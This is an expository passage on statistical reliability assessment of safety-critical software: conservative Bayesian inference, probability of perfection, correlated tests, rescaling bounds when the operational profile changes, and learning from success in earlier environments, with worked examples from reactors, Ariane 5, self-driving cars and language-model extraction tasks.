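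The worst-case prior also depends on the question. Its second point is at p for confidence in a bound, but at about 1/n for the mean pfd, where a program could plausibly have survived the tests and still do the most harm. Zhao and colleagues show that using one prior for the other purpose gives results that are too optimistic. In the vehicle example with θ = 0.9, the correct worst-case confidence after 10 million fatality-free miles is 90.9%. The prior that is worst for the mean puts the assessor's doubt at about 10^-7 per mile, almost ten times the required bound. Ten million fatality-free miles remove much of that doubt, so the calculated confidence rises to 96.2%. A company that made this mistake would believe it had met the 95% target when it still had to drive another 59 million miles.

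Salako and Muhammad therefore call the conservatism of CBI "relative, not absolute". An assessor can't use a conservative pfd from one calculation in another and assume that the result is still conservative. To make a conservative claim about the chance of surviving the next m demands, the assessor has to find the worst-case prior again.

### The probability of perfection

The limit at ε disappears if the program might never fail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so the assessor assigns a probability to its perfection. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, reserve such claims for extremely simple, extensively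 analysed components, such as the simpler of two protection channels.

Setting ε = 0 in the formula for posterior confidence turns θ into a probability of perfection:

P(X ≤ p | n failure-free demands) = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Enough failure-free demands will now support any bound above zero. With θ = 0.7, a bound of 10^-4 at 99% confidence takes about 37,500 such demands, compared with 46,000 under classical inference.

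The larger benefit concerns long periods of operation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving n demands as

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n,

where q is the pfd if the program is faulty. The second term dwindles as n grows, but the first stays the same. A 90% probability of perfection therefore guarantees at least a 90% chance of a lifetime without failure, however long the lifetime. Without it, Strigini and Povyakalo note, an assessor who wanted that assurance over 10,000 demands would have to demonstrate a pfd of 10^-5.

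This gives a partial escape from the even-odds result, in which a program that has run for some period without failing has only a 50% chance of doing so again. After t failure-free demands, the probability of surviving another t is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(2t)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^t].

The value is 1 when q = 0 and approaches 1 when q is large, because a program that unreliable would have failed during the tests. The minimum, which lies between these extremes, is 83% for θ = 0.5 and 97% for θ = 0.9, regardless of t.

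The floor alone is not enough for a regulator. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic faults and, if it does have any, a 1% chance of failing on each flight. Few people would accept that risk, so the assessor still needs evidence of some failure-free operation to limit the harm if the software does have such faults. Obtaining that evidence is much easier than showing a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by testing.

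A claim of perfection also holds after some changes of environment. If a program never fails on any class of demand, every q_i is zero and the class shares don't affect its probability of failure. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore expect the claim to hold in any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses. The claim would not have covered the move from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, which changed the range of demands.

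### Future operation and the effect of a failure

Salako and Muhammad work out the worst-case probability of surviving the next m demands for an assessor who divides the possible pfds into any number of ranges and assigns a probability to each. When the record has no failures, the answer is determined by one critical pfd, the value that best combines surviving the past demands with failing on the future ones. The worst-case prior places each range's probability as close to this value as the range allows.

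They compare the result with a uniform prior, for which 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. The CBI assessor's beliefs agree with the uniform prior but specify only the probabilities of three pfd ranges, divided at 10^-6 and 10^-4. This assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many. The highest range holds 99.99% of the probability. The uniform prior spreads this probability up to a pfd of 1, so a few failure-free demands remove most of it. The worst-case prior puts all of it at about 2.4 × 10^-4, where thousands of failure-free demands would be unsurprising. Nobody would be so pessimistic about a carefully built protection system, so 46,861 is not a practical target. But the comparison shows that nine tenths of the required evidence can depend on an unjustified choice of the prior's shape.

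A single failure greatly increases the amount of evidence that CBI requires. In the vehicle example with θ = 0.9 and a stricter bound of 4.12 × 10^-9 per mile, the formula requires 186 million miles with no fatalities. With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 3.88 billion miles are needed, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. They assume that no vehicle can have a rate below 10^-15, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. The worst-case prior places the 90% probability that the developers met their goal at exactly that rate. A vehicle that safe would almost never have a fatal accident, so the accident counts heavily against the developers having met their goal.

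Without a lower limit, the worst-case confidence after one failure is zero, because the favourable probability could all lie at a pfd of 0, which the failure rules out. Salako and Muhammad find the same for future operation when the assessor has stated beliefs about only two ranges. They argue that this shows the assessor stated too few beliefs and needs evidence that the program is very reliable without being perfect, and they reject the complaint that the result is too conservative. Strigini and Povyakalo also defend the result, because when a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service and look for the cause, and the earlier argument no longer applies.

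Salako and Muhammad also correct the common assumption that restarting the count from zero after a repair is the cautious course. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. Under the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. Restarting could require far fewer in total if the failure came early.

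### Where θ comes from

With CBI, the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior distribution, but still has to choose a value for θ. Zhao and colleagues would start with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after extensive operation. The assessor should then lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and may raise it after failure-free simulation.

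For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues see the architecture as the most promising source of confidence. Nobody can yet prove that a learned driving system is correct, but a simple monitor that brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. This makes a high θ conceivable. It doesn't establish 90% confidence in a rate of one fatality per nine billion miles, and they do not insist that anyone could defend their example at that level.

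Expert judgement is a weak substitute for such data. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products in a career and rarely finds out the true pfd of the good ones.

Development standards might supply better numbers. Rushby and colleagues consider DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical level and 26 for the least critical of the four they list. These objectives mostly concern documents and code, so meeting them is not direct evidence of a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues argue that the extra work makes sense if it raises confidence that the software has no serious faults. To quantify that confidence, they propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems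 that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address, or counting how many such systems have never failed in this way. They admit that both approaches have weaknesses.

Another problem with historical data is that nobody can be certain an earlier product was fault-free, since it may have had a fault that no user triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing a pfd of exactly zero with a very small one, which gives nearly the same predictions over a limited period. They also concede that evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and expect the approach to suit organisations that keep good records of their own products. The assessor must still decide how closely those products resemble the new one.

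Until such data exist, the formula may be most defensible when used in reverse. A regulator can solve for θ from the company's record and the required confidence, then ask what evidence supports that value. At 95% confidence, θ is 0.9 for 69 million clean miles and 0.69 for 200 million.

### Correlated demands

Every formula so far assumes that the demands are independent. CBI protects the assessor against unjustified details in the prior, but not against a wrong statistical model, so Salako and Zhao also let the assessor doubt independence.

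The analysis uses a model that Klotz published in 1973, which has two parameters: the pfd, x, and the probability λ that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. Outcomes are independent if λ = x and positively correlated if λ is higher, so that failures and successes come in clusters. If λ = 1, the first outcome repeats for the whole run. A program with a pfd of x then passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x, so even a poor program can easily pass them all, and tests after the first provide no more information.

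The first of their two papers on the subject assumes a complete prior for the pfd. The second, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), needs only the belief that P(X ≤ ε) = θ and the assessor's probability of correlation in each direction. Call the probability of positive correlation δ. If δ is smaller than 1 − θ and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the worst-case confidence becomes

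θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − p)^n + δ(1 − p)].

The last term does not depend on n, while every other term shrinks towards zero as the tests continue, so the confidence first rises and then falls. The table compares an assessor who is certain of independence with one who has a 1% doubt, using the values from one of their examples (θ = 0.75, ε = 10^-5 and p = 10^-4).

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if certain of independence | Confidence with δ = 0.01 |
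|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% |

The bound itself can change even more sharply. In another of their examples, with 100,000 failure-free tests and ε = 10^-5, the 99% bound is 4.7 × 10^-5 if the tests are assumed to be independent, but 0.1 if there is a 0.35% probability that they are positively correlated. Allowing for possible negative correlation makes no visible difference when there are no failures.

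The fall to 33.6% is partly due to the worst-case prior, which rules out a pfd below ε. A program with a pfd of 10^-5 would pass 500,000 independent demands less than 1% of the time, so perfect correlation becomes the better explanation of a clean run that long. If the program might be perfect, the confidence never falls. With a probability of perfection θ = 0.75 and the same 1% doubt, it levels off at 98.7%. The loss at 50,000 demands is harder to dismiss, because a good program is quite likely to have a clean run of that length. At 50,000 demands, the 1% doubt makes the remaining uncertainty about seven times as large.

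Salako and Zhao give practical reasons why a weak program might pass every test. The test generator may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the oracle may miss the failures that occur. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out either problem, so the assessor has to examine the generator and the oracle directly. A few failures can help, because a mix of successes and failures shows that the tests are not perfectly correlated. Confidence can then approach certainty again, though only after many more successes.

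A small δ is easier to defend for a reactor protection system, which resets after each demand, than for a vehicle, which may make several mistakes in a row when it drives into sudden bad weather. The mileage calculations above do not account for this.

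## Recalculating the claim when the mix of demands changes

The formulas for conservative Bayesian inference assume that the old and new demands follow the same operational profile. Sometimes an assessor knows how the two profiles differ. For example, a second reactor may have the same kinds of incident as the first but lose its grid connection more often. The assessor can then recalculate the claim for environment B using the share of B's demands in each class, provided the record from A gives the number of demands in each class.

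Bishop and Povyakalo derived a formula for this case. Their method is classical rather than Bayesian, so it uses no prior beliefs about the system. Its 95% or 99% confidence means the same as in the Sizewell B calculation.

### The worst combination of pfds

Suppose the system has passed all N of its tests, with n_i tests in each class i. If its pfd within class i is q_i, the probability of this record is the product of (1 − q_i)^(n_i) over all the classes. As with a single environment, the classical statistician rules out every combination of pfds that gives the record a probability below α. Bishop and Povyakalo look among the remaining combinations for the one with the highest pfd in B, X_B = Σ b_i·q_i.

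With m classes, the exact problem has 2^m − 1 candidate solutions, and the right one depends on the numbers. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace (1 − q_i)^(n_i) with e^(−n_i·q_i), which is never smaller. This rules out fewer combinations, so it can only raise the bound. Taking logarithms then gives a simple condition:

Σ n_i·q_i ≤ ln(1/α).

The condition acts as a limit on a total. Raising q_i by a small amount δ adds n_i·δ to this total and b_i·δ to X_B. The class with the highest ratio b_i/n_i has the fewest tests for its share of B, so raising its pfd adds the most to X_B for each unit added to the total. Raising that class's pfd first therefore gives the worst case. If its pfd reaches 1 before the total reaches the limit, the next to raise is the pfd of the class with the next highest ratio. Bishop and Povyakalo call this "bin-filling", because each class is like a bin that can hold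 no more than b_i.

Usually the budget runs out in the first bin. If that bin is class k, its worst-case pfd is ln(1/α)/n_k, and the bound on the whole system is

X_B ≤ max over i of (b_i/n_i) × ln(1/α).

One bin is enough if class k has at least ln(1/α) tests, which means three at 95% confidence and five at 99%. With fewer tests, the formula's result is still safe but higher than necessary.

### How many of the old tests still count

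If a_i = n_i/N is the share of the tests in class i, the bound can be written as

X_B ≤ S × ln(1/α)/N, where S = max over i of (b_i/a_i).

Without the scale factor S, this is the ordinary classical bound for N tests. The old record is therefore equivalent to N/S tests from B, at any confidence level. This total includes every test in the worst class, but only as many tests from the other classes as fit the new profile. In 1992, Miller and colleagues suggested discarding the surplus tests but gave no formal justification. Bishop and Povyakalo supply one.

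A short calculation shows why S is the right factor. Since b_i is never more than S·a_i,

X_B = Σ b_i·q_i ≤ S × Σ a_i·q_i = S·X_A.

S is therefore the largest possible ratio between the two pfds. The strain detector reached this limit, with a ratio of 200, because all its failures fell in the class whose share grew the most. Here the assessor can calculate the discount on the old record from the two profiles instead of guessing it.

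### An example with five classes

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the formula with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. If the tests match the operational profile, the 95% bound is ln(20)/3,000, or 1.0 × 10^-3. They then move a tenth of all demands from class 5 to class 3, which has only six tests.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests (a_i) | Share in B (b_i) | b_i/a_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
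| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

The scale factor is 51, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to only 59 tests from B, and the formula gives a bound of 5.1 × 10^-2. This is about 27% higher than the exact bound of 4.0 × 10^-2 because the exponential approximation is inaccurate for a class with so few tests.

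Taking an average instead of the maximum would be unsafe. In 2013 Ehrenberger proposed the bound ln(1/α) × Σ b_i²/n_i, which averages the ratios b_i/n_i, weighted by the shares b_i. For the shifted profile it gives about 6 × 10^-3, less than a sixth of the exact bound. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 2.07 × 10^-3, apparently without the factor ln(1/α).) The average is too low because nothing in the record rules out a system whose failures all lie in class 3.

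Extra tests in thinly tested classes, which Bishop and Povyakalo call padding, protect against such a shift. A class whose share of demands might rise by Δ needs N × Δ extra tests, which is 300 here. Class 3 then has 306 tests, and the bound for this shift returns to 1.0 × 10^-3. But if the tenth of demands might move to any class, the worst case is now a move to class 1, which would have 17.8% of the demands and 234 tests. The bound is then 0.178/234 × 3.0, or 2.3 × 10^-3. (The paper's table has 2.2 × 10^-3, but its text describes an increase by a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests to every class, which increases the original total by half, keeps the bound at 1.0 × 10^-3 whichever class the demands move to.

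Setting a minimum number of tests per class requires less testing. For 50 very rare classes, a minimum of five adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to claim 10^-3 at 99% confidence. The protection is modest, because five tests in 4,600 preserve the bound only while the class makes up at most about one demand in 920.

An assessor who knows nothing about the mix in B has to allow for the possibility that a single class makes up all the demands. Every class then needs as many tests as the whole system would need under a known profile. With five classes, a bound of 10^-3 at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 tests instead of 3,000.

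### Classes that nobody tested

For a class with no tests, n_i is zero and the ratio b_i/n_i is infinite, so the formula gives no useful bound. The bin-filling argument still works. The pfd of an untested class does not appear in the budget, so it can rise to 1 at no cost. In the worst case the system fails on every demand of that class, and the full budget remains for the others. If u is the total share of untested classes in B, then

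X_B ≤ u + max over tested classes of (b_i/n_i) × ln(1/α).

The bound therefore includes the whole untested share. If 1% of the demands in B belong to classes that never occurred in A, the bound cannot fall below 0.01, however many tests the system has passed in other classes. If the required bound is 10^-3, an untested share of 5 × 10^-4 leaves only half of it for the tested classes, which then need twice as many tests. On Ariane 5, the untested share u was close to 1, so the record from Ariane 4 supported no claim.

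The first few tests of a new class help only slightly. Based on that class's tests alone, the 95% upper confidence bound on its pfd is 0.95 after one failure-free test and 0.39 after six. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes 299 failure-free tests. The operator can also keep u at zero by not using the system where the untested class occurs.

The calculation covers only the classes of demand that somebody has listed. The Ariane 5 specification left out the rocket's trajectory, so anyone using it for the comparison could easily have set u to zero.

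### When the mix inside a class changes

Everything so far assumes that the pfd within each class, q_i, is the same in A and B. For the strain detector, this assumption fails if the assessor puts every ramp that requires an alarm into one class and both plants present only such ramps. The share of the class is then 1 at both plants, so S = 1 and the bound from plant A applies to plant B unchanged, although X_B is 200 times X_A. q_i is higher at plant B because a larger share of the ramps there fall in the narrow band near the threshold. If the band is its own class, S is 200 and the calculation is correct.

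Splitting a class never lowers S, because the ratio for a coarse class is an average of the ratios for its parts. Coarse classes therefore always look at least as favourable as fine ones, which gives a regulator reason to be suspicious of them. But fine classes contain fewer tests each, and some may have none. The formula doesn't determine how fine the classes should be, so engineers have to explain why the software should treat all the demands in a class alike.

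The failure rate within a class of demands can change even when the class's share of all demands does not. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models extract the official hazard statements for nine substances from European Chemicals Agency web pages, about ten times per substance. In the class of substances with two or more statements, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 7 of 69 runs, or about 10%. All seven failures came from one of the seven substances in the class. If that substance made up half of the requests in the class instead of one in seven, the failure rate in the class would be at least about 35%.

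Testers may also choose cases within a class in a way that matches neither environment. Developers of self-driving cars often divide road situations into "logical scenarios", each with ranges for speed, position or weather, and test examples of each. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers normally generate these examples with an optimiser or some other efficient method instead of following their frequency on the road. The observed failure rate is then the rate for the test generator's mix. Testers can still use it to derive a pfd for real driving, but only if they know how their mix differs from the real one both within and across scenarios.

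### Rescaling by code execution

If there is no natural way to classify the demands, an assessor can compare how often each segment of the program's code runs in the two environments, as Bishop (2002) does in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*.

Bishop starts with a program that has F faults, each of which the developers remove as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault has probability λ of causing a failure on each test, the probability that it survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T. This probability is highest when λ is about 1/T, but is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The probability that the program fails on the next test after T tests is therefore less than F/(eT), whatever the values of λ.

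To rescale this bound, Bishop assumes that each fault sits in a single segment, that every line of code is equally likely to contain one, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. Let segment j contain L_j of the program's L lines and run r_j times per test in A and r′_j times in B. The bound then grows by the factor

Σ (L_j/L) × (r′_j/r_j).

This factor is an average over segments, while S is a maximum over classes. An average is reasonable if faults are scattered at random, but Bishop acknowledges that they could all be in the segment whose use grows the most. The method also needs an estimate of F. Bishop and Povyakalo later applied their own formula to code segments, using the worst segment instead of an average and requiring no fault count.

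Bishop tried the method on a program that calculates reactor power and determines whether to trip the reactor, running it 10,000 times with each of three random input distributions. When most inputs had central values, the tests rarely reached the code for extreme values and never ran 6 of the 140 segments that could run. Moving from these tests to inputs concentrated at the extremes multiplied the failure rate bound by 346. Starting from uniform inputs, in which all values were equally likely, the same move multiplied it by only 1.2. Bishop also measured the failure rates of 12 known faults under each distribution. The program failure rates he calculated for switching between central and uniform inputs stayed below the rescaled bound in both directions.

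Execution counts can show that B uses untried code, and the results support Bishop's advice to add tests of the least used code. The main weakness, which he admits, is still that a segment may receive more of the values that cause failures even though it runs no more often. This happened on Ariane 5, where the faulty conversion ran on both rockets. Its execution ratio was therefore about 1, and rescaling the bound would not have revealed the problem. The strain detector's rounded time setting likewise affected every ramp at both plants.

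### When the new profile is uncertain

An assessor often has only an estimate of the class shares in B, and errors in the estimate matter most for rare classes. If a class accounts for one test in a million but its true share in B could be 10^-4 higher, S could be as high as 101.

A usage log can narrow the range. If m_i of M logged demands belong to class i, Tunctürk and colleagues put the expected share between

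m_i/(M + s) and (m_i + s)/(M + s),

where s is a small number that sets the weight of the prior. With s = 2, a class absent from a log of 100 demands could still have an expected share of 2%, and a class absent from 10,000 could have 0.02%. If nobody has tested the class either, this upper figure is a reasonable value for u, although the true share could be higher. The log also has to show which class each demand belongs to. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which a user's query does not reveal, so they would have needed a substitute such as molecular size. In the experiment they simply assumed a profile.

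They assessed a system in which the three models vote on each hazard statement. When substances with a single hazard statement made up 20% of demands, the range for the system's pfd was 0.036 to 0.062. When they let that share vary between 5% and 35%, the range widened from 0.0264 to 0.0382. The effect was modest because the upper limits for the two classes, 0.034 and 0.069, differed only by a factor of two. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a shift of similar size multiplied the bound by 40 because class 3 had almost no tests.

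The calculation builds on the Bayesian method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses a set of priors and lets evidence from one class affect the estimate for another. This helps when a class has few tests, but it makes the answer depend on how similar the classes are. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B each passed all 20 runs on substances with a single statement. Their upper limits in that class still differed, at 0.076 and 0.137, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B had failed often in the other class.

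*Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) also takes a Bayesian approach, for web services and other software that responds to requests. Its two-stage inference relies on information about how the input space divides into classes. The method is meant for profiles that differ from the one used in testing and for profiles that keep changing. A single recalculation with S cannot handle the second case. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still list coping with such change as an open question for self-driving cars, whose profile changes with new roads and roadworks.

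### Importance weighting in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem, which they call covariate shift, when the distribution of inputs changes after testing but the relationship between an input and its correct answer does not. For a fixed model, this is the same as assuming that q_i stays constant. The standard remedy, importance weighting, multiplies each test result by the ratio of that kind of input's frequency in B to its frequency in A. When the inputs fall into classes, this ratio is b_i/a_i, and the average weighted number of failures per test estimates X_B.

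This estimate is zero for any failure-free record, whatever the weights. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes the related limit that the method can reweight only failures that occurred in the sample. The estimate is also unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight. A safety claim therefore needs an upper bound on X_B.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) obtains such a bound by discarding some of the data at random. The paper studies models that return a set of possible answers, and a failure is a set that omits the correct answer. Each test input is kept with probability equal to its weight divided by W, the maximum weight. The kept inputs have the same distribution as B, so an ordinary binomial bound applies. On average, m/W of the m inputs remain, which is the same discount as N/S.

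This loss is sometimes avoidable. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the test data and about 1% of the inputs in B, so W is 21 and random discarding keeps about 5% of the data. Pournaderi shows that a weighted method can do better, because the relevant figure is the average of the highest weights, taken over a fraction of B equal to the error rate that the test has to certify. For an error rate of 5%, that average is 5.2, so the data are equivalent to about a fifth of their original number. This works because the subgroup's share of B is smaller than the permitted error rate, and even a model that failed on the whole subgroup would use only about a fifth of the allowance. Bin-filling limits the damage from a small class in the same way.

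Safety claims seldom benefit from this. With a required bound of 10^-3, the class that grows would have to make up less than one in a thousand demands in B. In the example above, class 3 makes up one in ten. Pournaderi also proves that the loss is unavoidable in the worst case, when every weight is either zero or W.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that the maximum weight can be very large even when two environments are nearly identical overall. In their construction, B could be the same as A except that 1% of demands move to a region that previously held one in a million. The two profiles still overlap by 99%, but the weight in that region is about 10,000. An assessor who judges whether two environments are "sufficiently close" by their overall similarity would miss this.

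Wang and Goel address this by capping the weights and tightening the target by the share of B that the cap leaves out. For a pfd claim, this means adding the omitted share to the bound, as for an untested class. It works only if that share is small. In the five-class example, capping the weight of class 3 at 10 would omit 8.2% of the demands, which is more than the 5.1% bound without a cap.

Many inputs, such as images and text, do not come in ready-made classes, so researchers have to estimate the weights from samples of A and B. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, explain that this is difficult when an input has many features, because the weights have to reflect every difference between the environments, even those that don't affect the answer, and this makes the results more variable. Their method first learns a shorter description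 of each input and calculates the weights from that. If the description leaves out something that matters, inputs with the same description can have different answers in A and B, which is the same error as using classes that are too broad. Collecting more inputs from B will not reveal this error unless someone also checks their correct answers.

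## Learning from success in several earlier environments

Recalculating a claim for a new mix of demands requires the class shares in environment B. An assessor who lacks them may still know that the program has run without failure in several other environments. For example, a component of a protection system may already be in service at dozens of industrial plants when the operator of a new plant wants to install it. Even if nobody knows how the new plant's demands differ from those at the other plants, the component's record there is evidence of how much its pfd varies from plant to plant.

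Littlewood and Wright's *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (1995) models this kind of evidence for a series of similar products. Their *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from Other Products* (1996) extends the model to one product in a series of environments.

### Two levels of uncertainty

The model's basic unit is a pair of one product and one operating environment. Each pair has its own pfd, and demands on it follow the Bernoulli model. The pfds of all pairs are independent draws from one distribution. This distribution is unknown, so the assessor needs a prior over the possible distributions.

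An assessor can learn about one pair from another because of an assumption that Littlewood and Wright call "indifference". Before seeing any failure data, the assessor has no reason to expect one pair to be more reliable than another. Littlewood and Wright still take it for granted that the pairs differ in reliability.

The assessor is therefore uncertain both about how reliable the program was in each earlier environment and about how alike the environments are. Observing more demands in one environment reduces only the first uncertainty, because it gives a more precise estimate of a single draw from the family. The assessor needs data from more environments to estimate how widely the draws are spread. Littlewood and Wright point out that assessors are far more likely to have a lot of data on a few pairs than some data on many.

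Let V(n) be the chance that a pair picked at random from the family survives n demands. If j earlier pairs have each survived n demands, the chance that the next pair survives its first m demands is

E[V(n)^j × V(m)] / E[V(n)^j],

where E is the average over the assessor's beliefs about the family. An assessor who already knew the family's distribution would have a fixed value for V(n). It would cancel, and the earlier records would have no effect on the prediction. All the learning comes from doubt about the family.

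Nuclear analysts use the same two-level structure for plant data. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005) calls it standard practice and gives the German ZEDB project and the Swedish T-Book as examples.

### A program that is perfect in some environments

In the simplest version of the model, the program never fails in a fraction f of environments and has the same known pfd, q, in all the others. Then

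V(n) = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n.

Suppose the assessor knows nothing about f and gives every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. The probability of perfection in any one environment is then 1/2. If the program survives so many demands in one environment that it must be perfect there, Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each f by f, and the average of f rises to 2/3. After j such environments, the average is

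∫ f^(j+1) df / ∫ f^j df = (j + 1)/(j + 2),

which is 10/11 after nine. Littlewood and Strigini used the same formula for successful development projects.

The table gives the result for shorter records, with q = 10^-4. These figures are calculations from the model, not results that Littlewood and Wright published.

| Failure-free record in earlier environments | Probability of perfection in the next |
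|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 10,000 demands in one | 57.7% |
| 46,000 demands in one | 66.3% |
| Unlimited demands in one | 66.7% |
| 46,000 demands divided equally among nine | 77.8% |
| 46,000 demands in each of nine | 90.8% |
| Unlimited demands in nine | 90.9% |

After 46,000 demands in one environment, the assessor has little left to learn from it. Dividing the same number among nine environments is more informative, even though each record is then too short to show that the program is perfect in that environment. This result depends on the prior. For two earlier environments and a Beta prior on f, Littlewood and Wright prove that an even division is better whenever the initial probability of perfection is at least one half. By their formula, an assessor whose initial probability was below about 1% would learn more if all 46,000 demands came from one environment.

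If the program had failed in one of the nine environments and been perfect in the other eight, the probability would be 9/11 instead of 10/11. The number of failures in that environment makes no difference, because a single failure shows that the program is imperfect there.

Each failure-free demand in B multiplies the odds of perfection there by 1/(1 − q), whatever happened elsewhere. Unlimited success in one earlier environment doubles the odds, as do about 6,900 failure-free demands in B. Unlimited success in nine earlier environments multiplies the odds by ten, and the same effect would take about 23,000 failure-free demands in B. A company could run that many tests. But if q were 10^-6, it would need 2.3 million, and the earlier record might be the only practical evidence.

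### The published results

In their main numerical example, Littlewood and Wright let the pfds in a family follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The assessor gives equal weight to all values of α and β within some range. Three earlier pairs have each survived 10^7 demands without a failure, and the question is whether a fourth will survive 10^7 more. The table shows the results for three of their twelve priors.

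| Evidence | α up to 1, β from 1 to 2 | α up to 1, β from 1 to 1,000 | Family's mean pfd at most 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 9.9% | 96.9% |
| Three earlier pairs | 75.0% | 75.0% | 97.0% |
| 10^7 demands on the fourth pair | 95.9% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Both | 98.9% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

Littlewood and Wright conclude that experience from earlier products or environments, even when it is extensive and flawless, can improve confidence only modestly. "Modestly" fits the result for the third prior, which was so favourable that there was little left to learn, but it seems too weak for a rise from 6% to 75%. Still, 75% leaves one chance in four of a failure over a period for which the program has already run without failure in each of three other environments. An equally long record in the fourth environment alone leaves about a 4% chance (one in 24). Adding the earlier records cuts this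 to 1%, and Littlewood and Wright note that this benefit is likely to cost the developers little or nothing.

They conjecture that the 75% follows a general rule. If j earlier pairs have each survived a very long run of X demands, the chance that the next will do so may approach j/(j + 1). This is not hard to derive for priors like the first two in the table. When X is large, a pair survives with probability roughly proportional to X^(−α), so k pairs all survive with probability roughly proportional to X^(−kα). Averaging over values of α down to zero gives a probability proportional to 1/(k ln X). Dividing the result for j + 1 pairs by that for j pairs gives j/(j + 1).

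This is slightly less than the (j + 1)/(j + 2) of the simpler version, which gives 80% after three perfect environments. With one earlier environment, the rule gives one half for a move to a new environment, the same as the even-odds result for a longer stay in the old one.

### How much depends on the prior

The first two priors both give 75%, but they give very different expected pfds. After 30 million failure-free demands in three other environments, the expected pfd in the fourth is 1.4% under the first prior and 0.016% under the second. An assessor who needed an expected pfd of no more than 10^-3 would reject the program under the first prior and accept it under the second. Littlewood and Wright warn that the expected pfd can be misleading in this model. When the only evidence is a failure-free record on the fourth pair, the first prior gives both a higher expected pfd and a higher chance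 of surviving the next 10^7 demands.

In the simpler version, three assessors could all start with a probability of perfection of 1/2 but disagree after seeing the same successes because they have different Beta priors for f. With α = β = 0.1, the assessor thinks the program is probably perfect in almost all environments or almost none. Perfection in one environment raises the probability of perfection in the next to 92%, and perfection in nine raises it to 99%. With α = β = 1, the uniform prior, the figures are 67% and 91%. With α = β = 10, the assessor is fairly sure that the program is perfect in about half of all environments, and the figures are only 52% and 66%.

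Littlewood and Wright prove that, among Beta priors with the same mean, a wider spread never reduces the benefit of earlier success. At one extreme, the assessor is certain that every environment has the same pfd, so each earlier demand counts as much as a demand in B. A proven-in-use argument that simply adds the old record to the new one relies on this assumption. They call it "rather absurd" as a description of anyone's beliefs about different environments. Among Beta priors with a mean of 1/2 that do not peak at both ends, the uniform prior is the most favourable, so success in one environment can raise the mean to at most 2/3.

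The family's prior can't be tested against data from only a few environments, however long each record is. Littlewood and Wright claim little realism for their examples and admit that some of their priors express very strong beliefs. They suggest using the model to check experts' claims. Anyone who claims more from similar systems than the model supports should have to defend the prior their claim implies.

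### Fewer prior beliefs, or none

*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) combines the family model with conservative Bayesian inference. The family here consists of products from the same development process, and the assessor states beliefs about f, now the fraction of those products that are perfect.

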